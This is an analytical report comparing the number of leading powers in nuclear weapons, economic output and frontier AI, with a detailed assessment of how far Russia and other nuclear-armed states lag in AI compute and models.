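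With Project Maven, the United States converted its lead in AI into something useful within months, but it took years to make the result a regular part of military operations, and one of the country's best companies dropped out. The Pentagon set up the project in April 2017 to find objects in drone footage with machine learning, and American forces were using early versions before the end of that year. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. Other companies took over, and by 2024 American officers were using the system to help identify targets for air strikes in the Middle East.

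Older technologies suggest that the inventor does not always gain the most. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers at the end of the First World War, yet by 1941 the Japanese and American navies had overtaken it in carrier warfare. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz explained such cases by how much money and reorganisation it takes to adopt an innovation. A lagging state with a flexible army might therefore get more from a second-rate AI system than a leader gets from a better one.

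The value of a lead also depends on the task. Kitchen distinguishes domains where rank matters, domains where the size of the gap matters, and domains where the winner takes a disproportionate share. A slightly better system for scheduling repairs improves an army's repairs only slightly. But in cyber operations, where software does the work itself, a small lead could be decisive if the better system finds a flaw the defender has missed, and the attacker needs no new factory to exploit it. Whether AI could help a state find and destroy an opponent's missiles is a separate and harder question.

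### Nuclear arms into influence

Nuclear weapons can be converted into influence quickly, because a leader can make a threat in a single speech. The leader loses little if the target gives in, but a great deal if forced to carry out the threat. How much of the weapons' power becomes influence depends on whether the leader wants deterrence or compellence, which means making an opponent change what it is already doing or give something up.

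In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help with compellence, which means using threats to force another state to change its behaviour. They examined more than 200 military threats that states made for this purpose between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, against about 32 per cent for the others. After adjusting for other differences between the cases, they found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than non-nuclear ones.

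Their explanation is that a threat of this kind works best when the challenger could seize what it wants, or could punish the target without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at both, because they would wreck disputed territory and a government that used them over a modest demand would face an enormous political backlash. In 1982 Argentina refused to leave the Falkland Islands even though only Britain had nuclear weapons, and Britain had to send a fleet.

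In the same year Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He looked only at crises between nuclear-armed states and asked whether the side with more warheads achieved its goals. His data contain 52 entries, one for each side in 26 pairings. The superior side won in 14 pairings (54 per cent) and the inferior side in 4 (15 per cent). He argues that a state expecting to suffer less in a nuclear war will run greater risks in a crisis, which puts pressure on its opponent to back down first.

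Both results could be right, because the studies asked different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state extract concessions from anyone, while Kroenig asked whether having more of them helps against another nuclear state. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data include only threats that were made, so targets that gave way out of fear before anyone threatened them are missing. The two researchers tried to correct for this kind of selection, but no correction can recover the missing cases. Kroenig's data include each pairing twice, once from each side, so the 52 entries contain much less independent evidence than 52 separate cases would. The effect of warhead numbers is also often hard to separate from other factors. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the United States had far more warheads, but it also had a stronger navy in the Caribbean, and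 it secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

Neither study tested whether nuclear arms help a state win better terms on trade or technology. If nuclear arms are unreliable even in military disputes, they would be unlikely to work well in a negotiation over access to AI chips. Corland might link the chips to arms control talks, which would at least not require anyone to believe that it would start a war.

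### Japan, the Soviet Union and Russia

Japan in the 1980s had the world's second-largest market economy, spent about 1 per cent of its national income on defence and relied on the United States for protection. It is an economic pole if each domain is counted separately, but Waltz's ranking leaves it out. The Plaza Accord of 1985 gives Waltz some support. Japan joined the United States and three European governments in a plan to push down the dollar, and the yen roughly doubled in value within three years, which hurt Japanese exporters. Military dependence may have made Tokyo more willing to agree. Fear that Congress would close the American market may also have done so, and in that case one economic power was putting pressure on another.

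Waltz expected the mismatch to disappear. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), he called it a structural anomaly for a country with a great power's economy not to become a great power, and he thought Japan would probably acquire nuclear weapons. More than three decades later, it has not. Japan had the money and technology to build them, so its government's choices and its alliance with the United States explain this better than any technical obstacle does. A theory based on what states could become will be wrong about a state whose government chooses not to use its potential.

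The late Soviet Union is a better case for Waltz. It matched the United States in nuclear arms while its economy stagnated and its computer industry fell further behind. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet general staff, warned that new electronics were making conventional weapons far more destructive, and he worried that Soviet industry could not keep up. Tens of thousands of warheads could not give the country a modern computer industry, and they did not prevent its breakup in 1991. Weakness in one domain eventually lowered its rank in the others, as a believer in a single ranking would expect. But Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and throughout that time other governments had to deal with a state that equaled the United States in nuclear arms while lagging behind it economically.

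Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and much of the imbalance. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, its nuclear warnings helped to keep NATO troops out of the war and made Western governments hesitate over some weapons deliveries, but they did not stop the deliveries or make Ukraine surrender. Baldwin, and Sechser and Fuhrmann, would predict this success in deterrence and failure in compellence. On a single ranking, Russia is a doubtful great power at best. A government choosing a partner in advanced technology could rely on that verdict fairly well, but it would be dangerous for a NATO government to rely on it when deciding whether to send troops.

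### The case against counting at all

Some critics would abandon both methods. The Heinrich Böll Foundation argues that position in a network can matter more than size. Iran is not a pole by any usual measure, but it borders the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil trade passes. When Iran blocked the strait, American naval superiority in the Gulf could not bring down insurance premiums for ships. The Dutch company ASML holds a similar position in AI. No count of AI poles would include the Netherlands, yet a decision in The Hague about export licences can slow a much larger country's progress.

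Bordachev (2024), a professor in Moscow, complains instead in *In Chase of Vanishing Poles* that polarity is an abstraction from the unusually stable decades of the Cold War. He observes that Russian and Chinese leaders use "multipolarity" to mean a more democratic world order, whereas in academic theory it means a handful of dictators among states, each dominating a group of smaller ones. Scholars have not settled whether a pole is one country or a coalition under a leader, and he thinks they should close the discussion.

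Bordachev's evidence is mostly about how people misuse the word, which is a reason to define it carefully but hardly a reason to stop counting warheads. The argument about networks is a more serious objection, because no list of the largest holders of a resource will reveal a chokepoint. But it weakens separate counts less than a single total, because an analyst who looks at AI on its own will soon come across ASML, which almost vanishes in a national total for the Netherlands.

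### Speed and loss

Waltz and Baldwin disagree more about the time frame than about the facts. Suppose Arvia scores 100 in AI and Corland, a rich country, scores 20. Corland spends enough to add 80 points, but half the spending is wasted and the rest takes five years to produce results. In a crisis next month, Corland's AI score is still 20 and its wealth makes no difference. In five years its score will be 60, but if Arvia's has reached 200 by then, Corland will have risen only from 20% of Arvia's level to 30%.

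Separate counts matter to the extent that states can't fully convert strength in one domain into strength in another, or can't do so before a dispute is over. If Corland could turn its wealth into AI strength within a week and without loss, that wealth would already count as AI strength, and Waltz's single ranking would be enough. If conversion were impossible, economic and AI power would always need separate counts. Real conversions fall between these extremes, and the same conversion can be fast enough for a decade of rivalry but much too slow for a crisis.

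## How many leading powers are there in nuclear arms, the economy and AI?

Analysts who count each domain separately usually find two poles in frontier AI, three in nuclear arms and several in the economy. The 2026 figures match that count if a pole is any state with at least about an eighth of the leader's strength. If the threshold is half, nuclear arms and the economy have two poles each, and AI has one, measured by compute.

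### Warheads

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The table gives each state's stockpile, meaning all the warheads its armed forces could use, and the number already on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Neither column includes the roughly 2,400 retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

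| State | Stockpile | Share of world stockpile | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 45.2% | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 38.0% | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 6.4% | 34 |
| France | 290 | 3.0% | 280 |
| Britain | 225 | 2.3% | 120 |
| India | 190 | 1.9% | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0.9% | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0.6% | 0 |

Most governments keep these numbers secret, so SIPRI's researchers estimate them mainly from reports and observations of each state's forces and from the amount of plutonium and enriched uranium it has probably produced. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated table from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same stockpiles as SIPRI, but the same people lead both projects, so their agreement is not an independent check. The head of US Strategic Command provided a better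 check in March 2026, when he told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than SIPRI's estimate. An error of that size would not change the order of the top three.

### The effective number of powers

The effective number of powers summarises how evenly states share a resource. To calculate it, we square each state's share, written as a decimal, add up the results and divide 1 by the total. As a formula, this is N = 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is the share that state i holds. Economists use the same calculation to measure market concentration, and political scientists use it to count parties in a parliament.

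When two states hold half each, the squares of their shares add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and N is 2. When one holds 90 per cent and the other 10, the squares add up to 0.82, and N is about 1.2. Squaring gives large shares far more weight than small ones, so a state with 1 per cent adds only 0.0001 to the sum.

For nuclear stockpiles, Russia contributes 0.204, the United States 0.144, China 0.004 and the other six states together 0.002. These add up to 0.354, so N is 2.8.

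The nuclear N of 2.8 is close to three mostly by coincidence, so it does little to confirm that there are three nuclear poles. If we leave China out and recalculate the shares, N is still 2.5. If we count only Russia, the United States and China, it is 2.3. Much of the gap between 2 and 2.8 therefore comes from the smaller arsenals of other countries, which no one proposes as the third pole.

N measures dispersion but does not identify the poles. If one state held 57 per cent of a resource and 43 others held 1 per cent each, N would be about 3, even though only one state would be a major power. To identify the poles, we also need to look at the individual shares and choose a threshold.

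### Two nuclear poles or three?

By warhead count, the nuclear domain looks closer to bipolar than tripolar. Russia and the United States together hold 83 per cent of the usable warheads, and China's stockpile is about a seventh of Russia's. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now. If China reached 1,000 and the other arsenals stayed the same size, N would rise to 3.0, but China would hold only a tenth of the world's warheads.

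The case for calling the nuclear order tripolar rests partly on the expected growth of China's arsenal. The US Defense Department predicted in 2022 that China would have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI's estimate of the arsenal rose by about 100 a year in 2023 and 2024, fast enough to reach that number, but only from 600 to 620 in 2025. China would now have to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by January 2030. One slow year may mean little because the estimates are rough, but it is a reason to treat the forecast as uncertain.

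China's nuclear rank changes greatly under other ways of counting. It has only about 34 deployed warheads, fewer than France or Britain, because it stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Yet Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Launchers matter to a government considering a first strike because it would have to destroy each one whether or not it could see a warhead inside. Stored warheads are a better guide to how large the force could become.

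The other part of the case is China's second-strike capability, which does not require as many warheads as its rivals have. China has built three large fields of missile silos, and the US Defense Department assesses that it has loaded more than 100 missiles into them. The department also reports that Chinese missile submarines are on patrol almost continuously and that China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch. The department has its own forces to fund, and China publishes too little for outsiders to check these assessments, although commercial satellite images have confirmed that the silos exist.

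The ability to retaliate is a reasonable standard for a nuclear pole, but more than three states meet it. France and Britain each keep a missile submarine at sea, and both have more deployed warheads than China. A standard of secure retaliation therefore yields at least five poles, compared with two under a standard of rough parity in warheads. Those who count three usually have American planning in mind, since the United States has to deter Russia and China at the same time but not its allies. That is a sensible way to plan a force, but it makes the count depend on alliances. Russia would arrive at a different number because it has to account for French and British submarines.

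"Tripolar" therefore fairly describes the rivalry among the three states and where China's build-up may lead, but the term is premature if powers are counted by the size of their arsenals.

### GDP

The economic ranking depends on how we convert currencies. Market exchange rates show what a country's output would buy abroad. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for local prices, so a haircut in Chengdu counts as much as the same haircut in Chicago. Because many things are cheaper in China, its economy looks much larger at PPP than at market rates.

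The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) projects that, at market exchange rates, the United States will produce $31.8 trillion of the world's $123.6 trillion GDP in 2026, or 26 per cent. China will produce $20.7 trillion, or 17 per cent. Germany follows with $5.3 trillion, then India and Japan with about $4.5 trillion each, and Russia is ninth with $2.5 trillion. Kovalenko reports these projections in *World’s largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*.

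At PPP, China leads with 19.8 per cent of world output in 2026, according to Statistics Times calculations from the same IMF edition. The United States has between 14 and 15 per cent and India about 9. Russia moves up from ninth place to fourth, though its share is only about 3 per cent.

The better conversion depends on the purpose. A government pays world prices for imported chips and lithography machines, so GDP at market rates is the better guide to whether it can afford them. PPP is more informative for soldiers and engineers, who are paid local wages. Russia's ability to keep a large army in the field in Ukraine surprised people who had looked only at its GDP at market rates.

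For economic output, N is about 9.6 at market exchange rates and about 13 at PPP. Both are far above the figure for warheads, because nearly 200 economies share the world's output while only nine states have nuclear weapons. A high N is good evidence that economic weight is widely dispersed, but weak evidence that there are nine or ten economic poles. Output drops steeply after second place, with Germany's economy, the third largest, about a quarter the size of China's.

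The European Union illustrates the difference between dispersion and polarity. Its members together produce roughly $22 trillion at market rates, slightly more than China. Treating the EU as one actor merges 27 economies, so the world economy becomes less dispersed and N falls from about 9.6 to about 7.5. But it also adds a pole, raising the number of giants from two to three.

The EU negotiates trade agreements as a single body, so in trade the economy plausibly has three poles. But its members still raise most of their own taxes and decide their own military budgets, so national figures are a more realistic guide to who could pay for a huge arsenal or many data centres. By those figures, two economies are far ahead of the rest.

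### Compute

The United States has a larger lead in compute than any state has in warheads or GDP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses customs and production data in *Geopolitics of AI* to estimate where AI chips have gone. It finds that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The squares of those two shares add up to 0.53. The remaining 18 per cent is spread across many countries and barely changes the sum, so N is about 1.9.

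N is close to 2 here, but the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, the other leader. N drops to 1.3 if we count only these two countries.

Several other methods give similar results. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted large clusters of AI chips by location and found that the United States had about three-quarters of their total performance and China had 15 per cent. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures chips by the electricity they draw, which puts China's share at about 11 per cent.

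*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that the location and ownership of computing capacity can differ, because companies rent it over the internet. If a Chinese developer trains a model in a Malaysian data centre, the chips count towards Malaysia's total. The figures for China are also incomplete because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data as a lower bound.

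Smuggling is the largest known gap in the data. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia.) The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute. If the 10 per cent figure leaves out all of these chips, adding the middle estimate would cut the American lead from seven to one to about five to one, and adding the highest would still leave it above three to one.

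Chinese production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. The United States is also vulnerable, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A war over Taiwan would cut off American supplies as well, although Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the chip trade.

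### Models

China is much closer to the United States in the quality of its AI models than in compute, but two sources differ on how close. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

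The *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". It found that they had traded the lead several times since early 2025 and that the best American model was ahead by 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

The sources disagree partly because they measure different things. Stanford's gap is a difference in Arena scores, as Fortune (2026) reports. Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. If the top rating is about 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which means the higher-rated model would win roughly 56 per cent of the votes.

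The 2.7 per cent lead has little meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6 per cent without any change in the models. Voters also cannot easily tell which of two models is better at finding a flaw in software or proving a theorem, so they may give similar ratings to models that differ in the abilities that matter to military planners. Epoch AI's index is the better guide to strategic strength because it covers harder tasks, though it too relies on tests and leaves out unreleased systems.

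China is a strong second by number of notable AI models. American organisations produced 50 in 2025, and Chinese organisations produced 30, double their total from the year before, according to Stanford report figures cited by The Next Web (2026). Counting only these two countries, N is 1.9. American private investment in AI that year was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. This comparison exaggerates the difference in total spending because it leaves out Chinese state money, but China has plainly produced good models with far less compute.

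One reason is that followers can learn from leaders. Laboratories publish some of their methods, and some laboratories release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Having such a model would not make a country an AI pole by Tugendhat and Ahlberg's standard. So far only the United States and China produce their own models near the frontier.

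AI therefore has one pole if compute is the measure and two if model quality is, provided that a state lagging by several months still counts as a leading power. Compute matters even when models are equally good, because it limits how many copies a state can run at once. If Arvia and Belmar had identical models and Arvia had seven times the compute, Arvia could run seven times as many copies to search for software flaws or design weapons. But Belmar would be at very little disadvantage on a task that needs only one good answer.

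### One threshold for every domain

The usual labels may partly reflect inconsistent standards. China counts as a third nuclear pole with 14 per cent as many warheads as Russia. India and Japan each have a GDP about 14 per cent the size of America's at market rates, and China has about 14 per cent as much compute as the United States. Anyone who counts China as a nuclear pole on size alone should also count India and Japan as economic poles and China as an AI pole.

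The next table applies the same threshold to all three domains. It uses stockpiled warheads, national GDP at market rates and Epoch AI's estimate of where compute has gone.

| Minimum share of the leader's total | Nuclear poles | Economic poles | AI poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | Russia, United States | United States, China | United States |
| One quarter | Russia, United States | United States, China | United States |
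| One eighth | Russia, United States, China | United States, China, Germany, India, Japan, Britain | United States, China |

A threshold of one-eighth of the leader's total gives two, three and several leading powers, as claimed, but the result is sensitive to the threshold. Raising it to 15 per cent would remove China from the nuclear and AI counts and leave only Germany alongside the two largest economies.

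The domains are mismatched at every threshold, though in different ways. At a high threshold, nuclear arms and the economy have the same number of poles, but Russia is a pole only in nuclear arms and China only in the economy. At a low threshold, China is a pole in all three domains, which then differ mainly in how many other states join China and the United States. It is therefore much safer to say that polarity differs between domains than to give the specific numbers of poles that usually accompany that claim.

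### The overall count

Scholars who want a single count of leading powers across the whole system disagree at least as much. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that the world is still unipolar. They accept that the American lead has shrunk and call the result partial unipolarity, in which China can challenge the United States near the Chinese coast but cannot match American military reach worldwide. They also think China's economic size overstates its strength in advanced technology. In earlier work, they argued that modern weapons are so complex that a rising economy now needs far longer to become a military equal than Germany or Japan did a century ago.

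In *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), Jennifer Lind concludes instead that China qualifies as a pole and that no third state does. She compared today's states with the great powers of the past, few of which equalled the leader. The Soviet economy, for example, was by most later estimates never much more than half the size of the American one, yet nearly everyone counts the Cold War as bipolar. China's economy is now 65 per cent as large as America's at market exchange rates and larger at purchasing power parity.

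In *First Among Equals* (2025), Emma Ashford describes the system as unbalanced multipolarity. She agrees that the United States and China are the strongest states but thinks that a group of lesser powers has become too capable to ignore. India, for example, kept buying Russian oil after 2022 despite pressure from Western governments. The high N for the world economy supports her view that strength is dispersed, but it does not settle whether the lesser powers are poles. A state can resist pressure without being a pole, as Kissinger noticed about American allies in the 1960s.

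This dispute is partly about thresholds, with Ashford setting the lowest and Brooks and Wohlforth the highest. They also weigh each kind of strength differently. Readers who care most about military reach and compute will find the case for unipolarity convincing, while those who look at total output and the quality of AI models will probably side with Lind. Lind has the better argument about China on present figures, because a standard that excludes China would probably have excluded the Soviet Union as well.

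A drawback of both her count and Brooks and Wohlforth's is that Russia is not a pole in either, although it has more nuclear warheads than any other state.

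## Which nuclear powers lag in AI, and how far behind are they?

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but the United States and China are lagging nuclear powers, meaning they are well behind the leaders in frontier AI. Their positions vary widely, because a government that can't build the best models may still be able to buy access to them, rely on an ally or download slightly older ones.

| State | Main access to frontier AI | Who could restrict it |
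|---|---|---|
| United States | Develops it | Nobody outright, though it needs Taiwanese chips |
| China | Develops it, some months behind the United States | The United States and its allies, through chips |
| Britain | Close ally of a developer | The United States |
| France | Ally and customer, with its own developer, Mistral | The United States, through chips and the strongest models |
| Israel | Customer with a strong technology industry | American companies and their government |
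| India | Customer with smaller models of its own | The United States |
| Pakistan | Customer for ordinary services; open-weight models | The United States and China |
| Russia | Weaker models of its own; Chinese open-weight models | China |
| North Korea | Largely cut off; open-weight models and illicit access | Few options remain |

Russia matters most here, because it has more warheads than any other state and is hostile to the country that leads in AI.

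### Russia's shortage of compute

Russia's official strategy aims to raise the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The target equals about 15,000 H100 chips at the high precision used for scientific simulations, or only about 1,000 at the lower precision common in AI. The larger number is probably right, because the starting figure roughly matches the combined score of Russia's machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers, which is measured at the higher precision. Even so, by Epoch AI's middle estimate, smugglers alone had brought 44 times that much computing power into China by the end of 2025.

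Russia has about 1.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China, according to 24hod.sk's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt*. These totals include ordinary web and banking servers, so they probably understate the gap in AI.

The shortage results largely from the war in Ukraine. In 2022 the United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia, and TSMC stopped supplying it. A Wall Street Journal analysis of trade data, carried in Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, found that Russia's imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84 per cent below their pre-war level. Trade data omit much of the smuggling, but that seems to be declining too. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* cites a Novaya Gazeta report that grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers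 in 2024 to dozens in 2026.

Russian factories cannot fill the gap. Hindustan Times reports that Russia aims to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030, while Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* puts the goal at a less advanced 65 nanometres. Leading manufacturers are already moving to 2-nanometre chips.

That leaves China as a source of chips. In May 2026 German Gref, the head of the state-owned bank Sberbank, said he hoped to run GigaChat, the bank's AI model, on Chinese chips. Sberbank had begun testing such chips in September 2025 but was not yet using them for GigaChat, according to Vedomosti's *Греф заявил о планах использовать китайские чипы для GigaChat* (2026). TimesLIVE's *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) notes that Sberbank has to compete with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for Huawei's best chips. Beijing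 could give Sberbank priority, but only by taking chips from Chinese companies.

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and one belonging to Sberbank. The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* reports that one Yandex site housed two of the company's three supercomputers, which use American A100 chips that Russia will struggle to replace. Yandex restored most cloud services within days by switching to other sites, but has not disclosed how many of the chips survived. According to 24hod.sk, the Yandex and Sberbank sites held about 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity. President Vladimir Putin has since approved a programme to build data centres in the mining regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, where old mines might shelter them, according to Glavcom's *Війна проти України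 руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту*.

### How far behind Russian models are

Estimates of Russia's lag range from months to years. In November 2025 Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy, told Reuters that the United States and China were six to nine months ahead, in an interview The Straits Times published as *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss*. In September 2026 Gref said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, which were another six months behind American ones, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026). By his estimates, Russia was about a year behind the frontier. He blamed the shortage of computing capacity and expected the gap to persist.

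Outsiders see a larger gap. On a Russian-language site where users rate AI models, the best Russian model ranked 25th in late 2025, below older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, Hindustan Times reports. That rank is hard to convert into months of lag because a few companies can fill many of the top places. Dubow (2025) compared GigaChat MAX to a version of ChatGPT released nearly two years earlier, based on its number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). Parameter count is a weak guide to quality because developers keep getting better results from small models. Neither estimate is precise, but Gref has an interest in making the gap look small, so a year is probably closer to the low end of the plausible range than the middle.

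Even a one-year gap could overstate Russia's ability to develop AI alone. ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* reports that developers trained even GigaChat and Yandex's assistant, Alisa, with the help of Western and Chinese models. A company that adapts a Chinese model can stay a few months behind it without being able to build anything similar from scratch. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, cites GigaChat and YandexGPT as evidence that sanctions made Russia more self-reliant. But Kommersant reports that clients of the main Russian cloud platforms increased their use of foreign models several-fold in 2026, with most of the demand shifting to Chinese ones.

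Russia has also lost many of the people it would need to catch up. Officials say that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not returned, according to Hindustan Times. Anna Fedosova, who used to work in Russia's technology sector and now runs a start-up in Prague, estimates that 70 to 80 per cent of the most talented AI workers have gone. That is one emigrant's guess, but the funding of Russian AI companies also suggests that the industry is weak. They raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion.

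Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, attributes Russia's lag in AI to weak property rights and the lack of independent courts, both of which predate the war. His best example is Nebius, a company that Yandex's founder set up in the Netherlands and that sells computing power to Microsoft. If Kiselev is right, Russia would regain access to chips much sooner after sanctions ended than it would win back its entrepreneurs.

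### What Russia's leaders say

In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In November 2026 he revised this, saying that even the latest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority and that a country must also reorganise its economy around it, according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). This view is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Russia, which has fallen behind in AI.

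Putin still wants Russia to have its own models. At the same conference he warned against a repeat of the situation where "someone presses a button for us" and everything stops, as Mint's *Russia’s AI ambitions marred by Ukraine war, labour shortage, western sanctions* reports. Vedyakhin compared countries with their own language models to a new "nuclear club" and counted seven members. Putin counted only three countries able to build models for sensitive uses such as defence, according to Dnes.bg's *Руският изкуствен интелект изостава, но имал отлични "традиционни ценности"*. Both counts include Russia, but they measure only whether a country has a model, so they would include a country even if it were a year behind the leader.

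### Building AI and using it in war

A state that is far behind in building frontier models can be much closer to the leaders in using AI in its armed forces, because many military tasks don't require a frontier model. For example, the software that helps a drone recognise a tank has to run on a small processor inside the drone, and its quality depends heavily on having good training images of tanks.

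Russia has concentrated on this kind of AI. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found computers powerful enough to recognise targets, but no communication parts that would let an operator control the drones. The drones flew in groups, apparently using visual markings to coordinate. The lack of communication parts is good evidence of autonomy but doesn't show that the drone chooses targets well, and CSIS notes that it has caused civilian casualties. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) was more cautious about both Russian and Ukrainian progress.

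Other Russian projects have had mixed results. The drone maker Kronshtadt has advertised AI-controlled swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone has used them in combat. Volunteers first built the more successful Molniya drone in garages from foam and plywood, and the state paid for mass production after it had worked at the front.

One way a lagging state can narrow the gap in AI use is to download open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones. CSIS reports that Russian developers adapt American, French and Chinese open-weight models for government and military work.

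Russia can also buy parts. CSIS traced 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American companies had made more than half and Chinese companies less than 9 per cent. But T2COM (2025), a US Army command, describes Russia as relying heavily on China for AI-enabled weapons, and Hindustan Times puts China and Hong Kong's share of Russia's advanced chip imports at 92 per cent. These findings are compatible because CSIS identified the manufacturer, while the trade data record where a shipment came from. An American chip shipped to Russia through Hong Kong therefore counts as Hong Kong's in the trade data.

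Theft is a third way, and KCSI argues that Russia makes up for its missing chips by exploiting or stealing foreign AI. A stolen model is a file, so a thief can copy it easily. But running a large model for thousands of analysts takes a lot of compute, and stealing one version doesn't give the thief the ability to make the next.

Finally, an army can use data from combat to improve its AI. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and builds no frontier models, but AI trained on its battlefield data often lets its forces hit a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. Russia has been gaining similar combat experience since 2022, which AI labs in California cannot easily reproduce.

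All of this helps less with tasks that need the strongest models, such as cyber operations, or many copies running at once, such as searching huge quantities of satellite images. Russia's success with drones is therefore weak evidence that it could keep up in those areas.

### The other lagging nuclear powers

Britain has the best access to advanced AI of the seven lagging nuclear powers. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading American models before their release. Britain also depends on the United States for the Trident missiles that carry its warheads, so a serious break with Washington would threaten its position in both AI and nuclear weapons.

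France builds its own missiles and has taken a similar approach to AI. The Paris company Mistral develops models, many of them open-weight, and the armed forces ministry has an agreement to use the company's technology. Mistral's models are generally weaker than the best American and Chinese ones. The company trains them on American chips, so France is less independent in AI than in nuclear arms.

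Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, has a strong technology industry but relies on American companies for cloud computing and the best models. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. An American company can therefore restrict a nuclear-armed state's military's access to its services even when that state is a US ally.

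A Stanford ranking of 36 national AI industries put India third, behind the United States and China, and Russia 28th, according to UNN's *Putin-technophobe hinders AI development in Russia, country loses IT specialists*. India has no model near the frontier, but the ranking covers the whole industry, including its workforce. India can also buy American chips and services, which gives it better access than Russia has. Pakistan has much less money and compute, but it can use ordinary commercial services and open-weight models. China already supplies most of Pakistan's imported weapons and could also provide military AI.

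North Korea is the most isolated, though not completely. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used its Claude models to get and keep remote programming jobs at foreign companies. This access is useful for fraud and hacking, but a supplier can end it by closing the accounts.

### What would widen the gap

Lagging states currently benefit because companies publish or sell strong models. If American developers restricted their best systems to trusted customers, Britain would probably still get access and Russia would not. Russia would lose more if Chinese companies stopped releasing open-weight models, either to make more money or because Beijing ordered them to. Russian developers would then have to rely on their own chips and researchers, and their lag would grow from months towards years.

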